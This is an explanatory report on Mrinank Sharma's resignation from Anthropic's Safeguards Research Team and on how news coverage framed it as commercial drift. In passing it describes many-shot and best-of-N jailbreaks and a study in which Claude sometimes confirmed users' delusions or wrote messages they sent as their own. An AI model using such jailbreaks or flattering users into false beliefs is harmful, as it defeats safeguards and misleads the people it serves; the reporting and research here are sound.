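# Mrinank Sharma's Resignation and the Claim of Commercial Drift at Anthropic

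## What happened on 9 February 2026, and who was involved?

Mrinank Sharma is a machine-learning researcher who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. On Monday 9 February 2026, his last day there, he posted on X his resignation letter to colleagues. Most of the letter was a farewell, but in one line he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Several news outlets took the resignation as a sign that Anthropic was trading its safety mission for growth.

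The charge matters more for Anthropic than it would for most technology companies, because its founders set it up as an AI developer that would take safety more seriously than its rivals.

### Sharma and the Safeguards Research Team

Sharma holds a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Early in his doctorate, he built statistical models of how well measures other than drugs and vaccines slowed the spread of COVID-19. He turned to language models later in the doctorate.

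Much of his published research at Anthropic dealt with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. He co-wrote papers on two kinds. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker resubmits small variations of one request until a version gets through. He also worked on a defence called Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that use a written list of permitted and forbidden content to screen both what users type and what Claude writes back.

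Anthropic formed the Safeguards Research Team after releasing that defence. Landymore dates the team's formation to early 2025 in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic named Sharma as the team's lead and listed nine other members. It said the team would make models harder to jailbreak, automate red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points), and develop ways to monitor models for misuse by people and for misalignment (model behaviour that developers did not intend).

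Sharma ran a research group that began with ten people, himself included, and was one of several teams at Anthropic working on safety. It worked closely with a broader Safeguards organisation, which built the infrastructure for releasing models, ran the safety mechanisms and maintained the rules for users. Headlines that called Sharma Anthropic's "safeguards lead" can therefore mislead a little.

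Sharma, in *Why I Left Anthropic*, a post on his Substack that reproduces the letter, listed the work he was glad to have done. Three items need a word of explanation:

- Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and to agree with them even when they are wrong; Sharma studied what causes it.
- Defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism are safeguards that stop a model from giving someone practical help in making or spreading a biological weapon. Sharma helped to develop some and to put them into live products.
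- A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Sharma described the one he wrote as among the first for AI.

Sharma wrote that he was proudest of two recent efforts: a set of internal transparency mechanisms meant to help Anthropic live up to its values, and a final project on how AI assistants might "distort our humanity". *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reported that a related study, which Sharma co-wrote, had come out the week before. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. In some of them, Claude had endorsed users' stories of persecution or written entire personal messages that the users then appeared to send word for word, though severe cases were rare.

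### Anthropic and its legal structure

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements there over AI safety. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei became president. The company's charter gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In a January 2026 announcement, Anthropic (2026) described its mission as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI.

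Making money was part of Anthropic's plan from early on. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on its governance, the company argues that useful safety research requires work on the most advanced models, which are expensive, and that commercial success helps pay for them. It also argues that a company can push its competitors towards better behaviour only if it is a serious competitor itself. Anthropic concluded that profit and public benefit do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions and often reinforce each other. It built its unusual legal structure for the extreme cases in which they might conflict.

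Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Twitter's directors, he explained, would have breached their duty to shareholders by rejecting such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

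How much the status requires of directors is less clear. In the post on the Trust, Anthropic said the law gives them "legal latitude" to consider the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, instead describes a requirement to balance the interests of stockholders, the people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose. Under either description, directors decide how much weight to give each interest. As Anthropic pointed out, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors under ordinary corporate law, so the public has no direct way to enforce that balance.

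The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board, is meant to fill some of that gap. The trustees' power comes from a special class of shares, and Anthropic planned for it to grow from electing one of five directors to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). However, Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

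When Sharma left, the Trust did not yet control the board. It had appointed two of the five directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi. The Trust's appointees became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan joined later, as Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment. The special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general stockholder vote came later still, with the stock-market listing of November 2026.

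### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's most specific safety promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first issued in September 2023. The company calls it a voluntary framework. No law required Anthropic to adopt it, and the company's board could revise it. Its central idea is that safeguards should get stronger as models become more capable, and Anthropic has to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready.

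Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force in early February 2026. It set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous enough to need stronger protection, in two areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the lower threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon. For AI research, the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely.

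Each threshold came with safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A level could include a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained system. The ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not a government hacking programme that had singled out Anthropic.

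Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. It counted a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated tuning as notable. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Staff wrote up the findings for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who together made the decision. Sharma held neither post. If the two decided to deploy a model, they had to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead, but they did not need approval from either body.

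If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until it had met the security standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an outside research group, some form of this pause commitment had been in the policy since the first version. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harshest steps, given the interim options.

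### February 2026 in order

The events that later commentary strings together took place within about three weeks.

- Early February: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an upgraded model. NDTV was among the outlets that pointed out that the resignation followed the release. Around the same time Dylan Scandinaro, an Anthropic safety researcher, announced a move to OpenAI as its head of preparedness. Hawley also counted two other recent departures, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who both said they were leaving to start something new.
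- 9 February: Sharma posted the letter and worked his last day.
- 10 February: Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, an assessment of whether the model might, on its own, act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) stated that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, though it was becoming harder to be confident about such judgements.
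- Later that week: Sharma republished the letter on Substack. He had not expected so many people to read it, he wrote, and he would now enter a period of silence.
- 13 February: Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).
- 24 February: Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the RSP with version 3.0, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite.

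The older policy, with its pause commitment, was thus still in force on the day Sharma left, and for fifteen days afterwards.

### What "commercial drift" means

Commercial drift, shorthand for what the outlets suspected, is when a company lowers its safety standards over time because it needs revenue, investment or customers. Saying that Anthropic drifted and that Sharma's resignation is a sign of it involves three separate claims.

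One version of the claim is that Anthropic's standards fell. Drift implies a change, so the comparison has to be with what Anthropic itself promised or did earlier, rather than with a critic's ideal that it never met. Part of this is fairly easy to check, because Anthropic publishes the old versions of its RSP alongside the new one. Day-to-day practice is much harder to see from outside.

Another claim is that commerce was the cause. A company might loosen a rule to ship a product or please an investor, but it might also do so because the rule proved unworkable, its view of the danger changed, or a government pressured it. The published text could look much the same in each case, so evidence about the cause has to come from other sources, such as internal documents, testimony from people who took part, or a pattern across many decisions.

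The last claim is that the decline had something to do with Sharma's decision to resign. This claim is about Sharma's reasons, so whether Anthropic had drifted doesn't settle it. Sharma might have left for private reasons even if the company had drifted badly, or might have resigned because of a mistaken belief that standards were slipping.

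## What did Sharma's letter say about Anthropic?

Sharma said little about Anthropic in the letter, and most of it was complimentary. The letter is a little over 500 words long, plus four footnotes and a closing poem, and he criticizes the company in only one short passage.

### The letter in order

Sharma began by thanking his colleagues. He admired their wish to act with integrity in a difficult situation, their willingness to make hard decisions and "stand for what is good", their brilliance and their kindness. People are usually polite when they leave a job, so the praise is only weak evidence that he thought all was well. But he praised how his colleagues made decisions as well as their kindness, which would be odd if he believed the company had stopped making good decisions.

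Next he wrote "I've achieved what I wanted to here", and listed his work on sycophancy, bioterrorism and safety cases. So he gave one ordinary reason for leaving before he raised any worry.

Sharma then wrote that the world is "in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI and bioweapons were only two. In a footnote he noted that some people call this the "poly-crisis" or "meta-crisis", and he recommended *First Principles and First Values* by David J. Temple. (PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* unkindly described the book as the bible of "CosmoErotic Humanism".) Sharma argued that humanity's wisdom has to grow as fast as its power to affect the world. Read alone, the "in peril" line sounds like a warning about something alarming he had seen in the lab, but he mentioned no unreleased model and no incident at Anthropic.

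He then wrote about values and pressures, in the passage that drew most of the attention, before explaining why he was leaving. He wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity" and drew on more of what was particular to him. He also wanted to explore the questions that felt essential to him, and he quoted the poets David Whyte and Rainer Maria Rilke on such questions. "For me, this means leaving," he wrote. He did not urge anyone else to leave or ask Anthropic to change anything.

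Sharma did not know what he would do next. He felt drawn to writing that treats "poetic truth" and scientific truth as equally valid, and thought both had something to offer people who develop new technology. He hoped to take a poetry degree and to do more facilitation, coaching, community building and group work. The letter ends with William Stafford's poem *The Way It Is*, about a thread a person holds on to while everything around it changes.

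Reporters struggled to tell from the letter what Sharma thought was wrong. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*, published the same day, said only that he was deeply concerned about "something". Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

### The passage about pressures

The critical passage is two sentences long. Sharma wrote that "throughout my time here" he had often noticed how difficult it is to let "our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in the organisation ("where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most"), and in society more broadly. The Decoder took this to suggest that Anthropic had "drifted away from its founding principles".

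Sharma described a difficulty that had been there all along, though, whereas drift is a change over time. He joined a month before Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy, so he was there for the policy's entire history up to February 2026. If he met these pressures from the start, the events of early 2026 cannot have created them. Constant pressure could still weaken a company's standards, and the pressure could have grown as the company did, but Sharma did not say that either had happened.

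Sharma also did not say that Anthropic gave in to pressure. A company can be under pressure every day and mostly resist it. But he probably would not have stressed how hard it was to live by one's values if everyone around him had always managed it. The natural reading is that he thought both he and Anthropic sometimes fell short. He named himself first when listing where he had seen this difficulty, which suggests that he did not mean the passage as an accusation against his employer.

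Sharma also did not say in this passage where the pressures came from. He named no product, investor, customer or decision. Revenue is an obvious candidate because Anthropic sells access to its models, but competition with other AI developers, a government's demands or a shortage of time might feel much the same to an employee. The sentence is consistent with the suspicion that money is the problem, but it does not mention money.

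### The two confidential documents

The best evidence for a more critical reading is in a footnote Sharma attached to the words about pressures. He wrote that he had covered the subject in more detail in two documents. One has the title *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the other is called *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He added that he would like to share them but that internal confidentiality agreements prevented it.

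Sharma had taken these pressures seriously enough to write about them at length more than once. The second title refers to strengthening "our safety mission", which suggests that this is what the letter's vague phrase "what matters most" meant, and that he probably thought the mission was not strong enough. The word "accountability" suggests he wanted people at Anthropic to have to answer for how well they kept to it.

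The first title is harder to interpret. It might refer to planning for a future in which AI could be very dangerous but the evidence remains unclear, though this is a guess from six words and nobody outside the company can check it. That subject would have been timely, since Anthropic acknowledged the day after he left that it was getting harder to be confident its newest model was below a danger threshold.

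The letter's main text fits the second document well, because Sharma counted the internal transparency mechanisms among the work he was proudest of. His team's job was to study misuse of AI models, yet he spent some of his last months working on how Anthropic itself behaved, presumably because he thought it needed the help. But Anthropic evidently let him do this work, and he left proud of it. He did not say what the mechanisms were, whether the company adopted them all, or whether they were working when he resigned.

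Sharma wrote of contributing in a way that felt fully in his integrity. If leaving would let him do that, staying presumably did not. He may have thought Anthropic was compromising on safety. He may also have come to want a different kind of life, as the rest of his sentence, about bringing more of himself to his work, suggests. Both may well have been true.

### His final project

Outsiders cannot read the two documents, but a paper is available from the last project Sharma mentioned, on how AI assistants might make people "less human". In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with Claude were leaving people less able to think and act for themselves. They submitted the paper on 27 January 2026, thirteen days before Sharma's last day.

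The researchers called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

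The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of distortion. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

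The table combines rates from the paper and Anthropic's write-up of the study. The last column covers conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted against their values. It includes both moderate and severe cases, so its figures can be higher than the severe rate.

| Form of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
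|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, against less than 1% for software development. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later told it that they regretted doing so, typically with comments like "It wasn't me."

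Two further results were more awkward for Anthropic. The first came from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the increase to the new models. The rise took several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may also have changed.

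The second awkward result was that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which they often regretted. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

This matters because developers use human ratings to train their models, often through a preference model, a separate system that learns to predict which answers people will like and rewards the assistant for producing them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of these with 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing those replies did not make disempowering ones much more common, although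 the raw thumbs-up data might have suggested it would, and it did not make them much rarer either.

Of everything Sharma published around the time he left, this paper comes closest to alleging commercial drift. The researchers described a "troubling incentive structure" in which training an assistant to please users in the moment may produce one that is bad for them. Pleasing users also helps a company keep its customers. But the argument applies to any company with a popular chatbot, and the researchers did not claim that Anthropic had knowingly chosen approval over its users' interests.

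The study also helps explain the letter's wording. Its definition of disempowerment depends on whether people's actions fit their values, which is very close to what Sharma wrote about himself, the organisation and society. He also drew on the same writers in both texts. The paper cites Temple's book, and its acknowledgements include Sharma's thanks to Rob Burbea, the Buddhist teacher from whom he borrowed the letter's phrase "ways of knowing". So when he wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, he was probably applying an idea from his research rather than hinting at a particular scandal. That is not a reason to dismiss the footnote, since a general idea could still have led him to specific complaints about Anthropic.

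### What Anthropic's publication of the study shows

Anthropic publicised *Who's in Charge?*, a paper that a company suppressing inconvenient safety research would have had reason to hold back. In doing so, it admitted that its safeguards mostly looked at individual exchanges and so might miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. Senior staff knew about the work. The researchers thanked Jan Leike, who leads safety research at Anthropic according to The American Bazaar, for his comments. The paper was later on the poster programme of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

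The American Bazaar also described the case of Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025. He reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated by the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use. Sharma made no such complaint in his letter, and his own critical study had just come out.

Anthropic presented the findings more gently than the researchers had. In its write-up, it emphasised that users were "voluntarily ceding" their autonomy and said it believed other AI assistants would show the same patterns. It reported the rise over time but didn't mention that the rise coincided with two of its own model releases. It also left out the test of the preference model. The write-up referred readers to the paper, which included both.

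A more general problem with relying on research that a company chooses to release is that outsiders cannot know what it decided not to publish. Anthropic itself also acknowledged, in a later post about giving outside researchers access to its data, that analyses published by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions". In this case the severe rates were low and competitors probably shared the problem, so publishing did Anthropic little harm. The study is decent evidence that the company would tolerate unflattering research about its product. It does not show how the company responded to criticism of its own decisions, which seems to have been the subject of at least one of the two confidential documents.

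### What Sharma has said since

Sharma posted the letter on Substack later that week under the title *Why I Left Anthropic*, but he added no new reasons. In a short introduction, he wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly, and mentioned invitations to podcasts and news programmes. By then several outlets had offered their own explanations for his resignation, which he neither endorsed nor corrected.

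"There is a lot I want to share," Sharma wrote, but the attention his letter received had taught him that words have weight, and he wanted to use his voice wisely. For the time being, he would keep to the silence he had planned before the letter spread. PC Gamer reported that he intended to become "invisible". He ended the introduction by telling readers they would hear from him soon.

Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no later statement from Sharma about Anthropic or his reasons for leaving, though they may have missed a post on X or Substack.

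## How did news outlets link the resignation to commercial pressure?

Sharma gave no commercial reason for leaving. The outlets that suggested one mostly did so by presenting his letter alongside other news about Anthropic, such as a model release, a funding round and the company's dealings with governments. The examples varied by outlet, and none of the articles discussed here included them all. Someone who read several could easily think that Sharma had cited these events himself.

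### The Decoder's list of compromises

The fullest case appeared in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, a short item on a site that covers AI news. Anthropic, it argued, was "starting to feel the OpenAI effect": growing commercialisation and the need to raise billions of dollars were forcing the company into compromises. It named three of these:

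- taking money from authoritarian regimes
- working with the US Department of Defense and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments
- praising Donald Trump

The next sentence began with "Now" and reported that Sharma was leaving, as if his exit were the latest event in the same series.

The Decoder attributed all three examples to the need for money without arguing for the connection in any of them, and the connections differ. The first is plainly commercial, because a company that badly needs capital might accept an investor it would otherwise refuse. Military work brings in revenue, but a company might also do it because it wants its own country's armed forces to have good AI. Praising a president earns nothing directly, though a company might hope for contracts or friendlier regulation in return.

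The only source The Decoder listed was Sharma's post on X, and Sharma mentioned none of the three examples. They may still be accurate, but they are The Decoder's evidence about Anthropic rather than Sharma's.

The Decoder quoted the passage about pressures in full, so its readers could check the interpretation against Sharma's words. It did not mention Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's valuation in this item, though it covered both separately on the same news page. Other outlets brought those two examples into the story.

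### The new model and the $350 billion figure

The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* that Sharma had resigned days after the release of Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic was in talks over funding that "could value" it at $350 billion. NDTV did not itself claim that either fact explained the resignation, but attributed that claim to unnamed social media users.

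One of these users wrote that the people building guardrails and the people setting revenue targets "optimise for different variables", and that safety staff leave once they have lost enough internal battles. Another suggested that investor pressure "could be" the cause. NDTV described the people interpreting the letter as "tech experts and commentators", but gave no indication that any of them had inside knowledge of Anthropic. The remark about internal battles plausibly describes how a safety team might lose influence, but it is very weak evidence about Anthropic itself.

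NDTV also reported speculation that Anthropic's push to ship quickly had made its model less safe, and linked this to Sharma's mention of his final project, on how AI assistants might distort people's humanity. That link is mistaken because the conversations he and his colleagues studied took place well before Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

In *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*, written for the British radio station LBC, Elliott put the resignation "a week after" the release. Elliott added that Anthropic was raising more than $20 billion, was reportedly preparing to list its shares, and had "ploughed ahead" with ever more powerful models despite Amodei's warnings about them. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* includes nearly all of this too.

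Both articles also misquote Sharma as writing of "interconnected crisis" where he wrote "crises". Both carry the same tribute from Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which Eastern Eye credited to The Telegraph. The writers most likely worked from one Telegraph report. If so, their agreement on the model, the fundraising and the planned listing counts as one report rather than two.

The outlets gave different valuations for Anthropic. On 10 February Hawley called it a "$183 billion AI company", apparently using a figure from an older funding round. NDTV treated $350 billion as a possible outcome of talks, while Elliott and Eastern Eye wrote of a "$350 billion" company as though investors had already agreed to that valuation. A week later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, gave $380 billion.

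The last two figures describe the same deal. A pre-money valuation is what investors and the company agree the company is worth before the new investment, and a post-money valuation adds that investment. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so its pre-money valuation was $350 billion. None of these numbers is much evidence about safety. A high valuation means that investors expect Anthropic to earn a great deal, which could create pressure, but it does not show that they asked for anything or that Anthropic changed a decision to please them.

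### Comparisons with OpenAI

Several outlets made it seem natural to link the resignation to commercial pressure by mentioning Sharma alongside people who had left OpenAI. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026), a four-paragraph newsletter item of 11 February, is a restrained example. It said that Anthropic's explicit goal had been to create safe AI. It then described how two members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, quit in 2024 and said the company put financial gain ahead of reducing danger.

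Semafor did not write that Anthropic had done the same, though a reader might well infer it from the order of the paragraphs. It did not mention Opus 4.6, the valuation, Gulf investors or the Pentagon. It did report that Amodei had called at Davos for regulation to make the industry's leaders slow down, which fits poorly with the idea of a company that cares only about growth.

Other outlets compared Sharma with Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The Phoenix television station ABC15 covered both resignations in *AI safety shake-up* and wrote that such exits raised questions about whether commercial pressures were "beginning to outweigh" long-term safety commitments. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) also covered departures from xAI. It said that people's exact reasons varied, but found a common thread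 in ethical concerns at companies rushing out products. Tech Brew wrote that employees at AI companies have to balance user safety against "their employers' need for more revenue".

Hitzig did object on commercial grounds, arguing that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". When an article reports both resignations under one theme, readers can easily take her reason to be Sharma's too. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* went furthest in linking the two, stating that both researchers had expressed grave concern about the erosion of guiding principles. Hitzig had written of "erosion", but the only evidence the article gave for Sharma was his worry that AI might distort humanity, which concerned chatbots' effects on their users.

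The pairing is also odd because the one practice Hitzig named in her objection was advertising, and Anthropic had just paid for a Super Bowl commercial attacking OpenAI for running ads.

CNN (2026) discussed the week's departures in the context of OpenAI and Anthropic's race towards initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares on the stock market. It was more careful about Sharma himself, writing that his letter contained "only vague references to Anthropic" and that he had not said why he was leaving. The second statement is slightly overstated, since he had given some personal reasons, but it is closer to the letter than the claim that he left over money.

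Some of that caution disappeared as the story spread. CNN had written that some departing staff thought their companies were moving too fast and playing down the technology's shortcomings. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) described the companies as moving too fast "in the race to monetize artificial intelligence". Entrepreneur probably relied on CNN, because it repeated CNN's mistake of dating the letter to Tuesday, directly above a copy of Sharma's post dated Monday 9 February. Entrepreneur seems to have added the race to monetise, at least as an explanation for Sharma's resignation, when it rewrote CNN's story.

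### Where the paraphrases departed from the letter

Many outlets paraphrased the letter, and small changes in wording altered what Sharma appeared to be alleging. The last column of the table gives what he wrote.

| Outlet | The outlet's version | Sharma's letter |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Company values are "declining" | He had seen the difficulty "throughout my time here" |
| Semafor | "The safety team" faces the pressures | "We" face them "within the organization" |
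| NDTV | Constant pressure "meant setting aside" his values | There are pressures to set aside what matters most |
| Elliott | He left "because he faced" pressures | He described the pressures, then explained leaving in terms of integrity and the questions he wanted to explore |
| Global News | He left over crises "ranging from bioterrorism" to sycophancy | He listed his work on both among his achievements |
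| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | The pressures arise within "organizations" | They arise within "the organization", meaning Anthropic |

The Decoder's "declining" matters most, because it adds a change over time that the letter doesn't describe. NDTV's version is nearly as important, because it turns pressure to give something up into actually giving it up. Neither is an absurd guess about what Sharma meant, but a reader who saw only the headline or the paraphrase would not know it was a guess.

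Semafor made a subtler error by writing as if only the safety team faced pressure. That suggests a conflict between safety staff and commercial managers, much as NDTV's anonymous user imagined. Sharma's "we" covered the whole organisation, including himself. NDTV ended its quotation before the words about "broader society", which made the difficulty sound more particular to Anthropic.

Several outlets also overstated Sharma's role. NDTV's headline called him Anthropic's head of AI safety. The headline of Notebookcheck's *The world is in peril* did the same and added that he was "unable to reconcile his work with his values". Anthropic told CNN that he had not held that post. The error made the story look stronger than it was, because the exit of the person in charge of all safety work would be much more worrying than the exit of one research team's leader.

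Most of these mistakes sharpen the accusation against Anthropic. The one from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East softens it by making a remark about Anthropic sound like a remark about organisations in general. There is no need to suspect bad faith, because reporters had to write a news story about a letter that contained very little news, and a definite complaint is easier to report than a vague one.

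### Coverage that doubted the story or left it out

Some outlets focused on how vague the letter was. Gizmodo accused Sharma of "extreme vagueposting", internet slang for hinting at a problem in public without saying what it is. PC Gamer was ruder and joked that perhaps his stock had just vested, meaning that he had worked at Anthropic long enough to own shares it had promised him, but it offered no evidence. Money might still have mattered in a way unrelated to Anthropic's standards, since someone with valuable shares can more easily afford to leave a job and study poetry.

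Both still read the letter as criticism of Anthropic. Gizmodo wrote that Sharma "seemed to suggest" the company was not living up to its image as the good AI developer. PC Gamer found an "incendiary implication" that Anthropic might be departing from its principles "to compete". Neither writer had any patience with the letter or was reading it generously to build up a whistleblower, so their agreement is modest evidence that the hint is really there. But PC Gamer added the idea that competition was the cause, which Sharma had not written.

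The most careful objection came from the Indian news site South First. Its essay *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) disputed a popular story that Anthropic rushed out a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February to prove it was serious about safety, after a safety leader resigned on 9 February. South First replied that when Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for any future model that exceeded it, so the report was already due. The essay argued that people connected the resignation letter and the report because both dealt with the strain of making decisions under uncertainty, and that public evidence did not support a causal link.

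South First also explained why the letter spread so widely. Sharma described his feelings in detail but was vague about the institution, so readers could "project their priors onto it". Someone who already distrusted Anthropic would see an insider confirming the worst, while someone who thought well of it would see a tired researcher leaving to write. Even this essay made the mistake once, describing the letter as about pressure and "values drift".

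The same objection applies to the stories that linked the resignation to the release of Opus 4.6. By Tech Brew's count, Anthropic had released five major models in the past year. At that rate, about one day in ten falls within a week after a release, so the timing is a mild coincidence at most. Even more days would closely follow some company news if other products, funding and policy updates were counted. Sharma also told colleagues that his last day "will be" 9 February, so he wrote the letter at least slightly in advance, and someone leading a team would normally give notice. He may well have decided to leave before the model came out. But he could have known about the release long before the public did, so the dates do not rule out a connection.

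Some outlets reported the resignation without a commercial explanation. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* quoted the key passage in full and used none of the examples about Anthropic's money, model or military work, though it did mention OpenAI's advertisements. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) grouped Sharma with people frightened by how quickly AI was improving, and gave poetry as part of his reason for leaving. Reporters could thus draw a story about dangerous technology from the same letter as easily as one about commercial pressure.

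### The argument step by step

Together, the news reports form an argument that no single outlet made in full. The steps of that argument are below, each with the evidence the outlets had for it.

1. People at Anthropic constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. This comes from the letter.
2. What matters most is safety. This is an inference from the letter, helped by the title of one of Sharma's confidential documents.
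3. The pressure comes mainly from the need for revenue and investment. This rests on outside facts.
4. Anthropic gave in to that pressure when it took money from authoritarian regimes, worked with the Pentagon and Palantir, and praised Trump. This rests on outside facts and on a judgement about the company's motives.
5. Anthropic also rushed out Opus 4.6 at the expense of safety. In the coverage, this rests on timing alone.
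6. Anthropic's safety standards are therefore lower than they used to be. This depends on steps 4 and 5, and the letter does not support it.
7. Sharma resigned because of the decline. This rests on timing, with a little help from his wish to contribute in a way that felt fully in his integrity.

The conclusion is that his resignation is a sign of Anthropic trading safety for growth.

Anthropic's chief executive soon lent support to the idea that the pressure was commercial. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 17 February that Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Amodei added that the company's safety work made this harder, and that the pressure "to survive economically, while also keeping our values" was incredible. Quiroz-Gutierrez did not mention Sharma, but Amodei described a strain between pressure and values at the same company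 within days of the letter, and he explicitly attributed it to commerce. This makes it considerably more likely that commercial pressure was at least part of what Sharma had in mind. It does not show that Anthropic compromised its values, since Amodei presented the company as struggling to keep them while surviving economically.

The inference from step 4 to step 6 is weaker than it looks, because "values" covers more than safety. Taking money from an authoritarian government might be a serious moral compromise without changing any test or safeguard. The Decoder wrote of "founding principles", which is broad enough to include such a case. None of these outlets connected the money or the contracts to a weaker test, a missing safeguard or a broken promise, which would be necessary to show commercial drift in safety standards.

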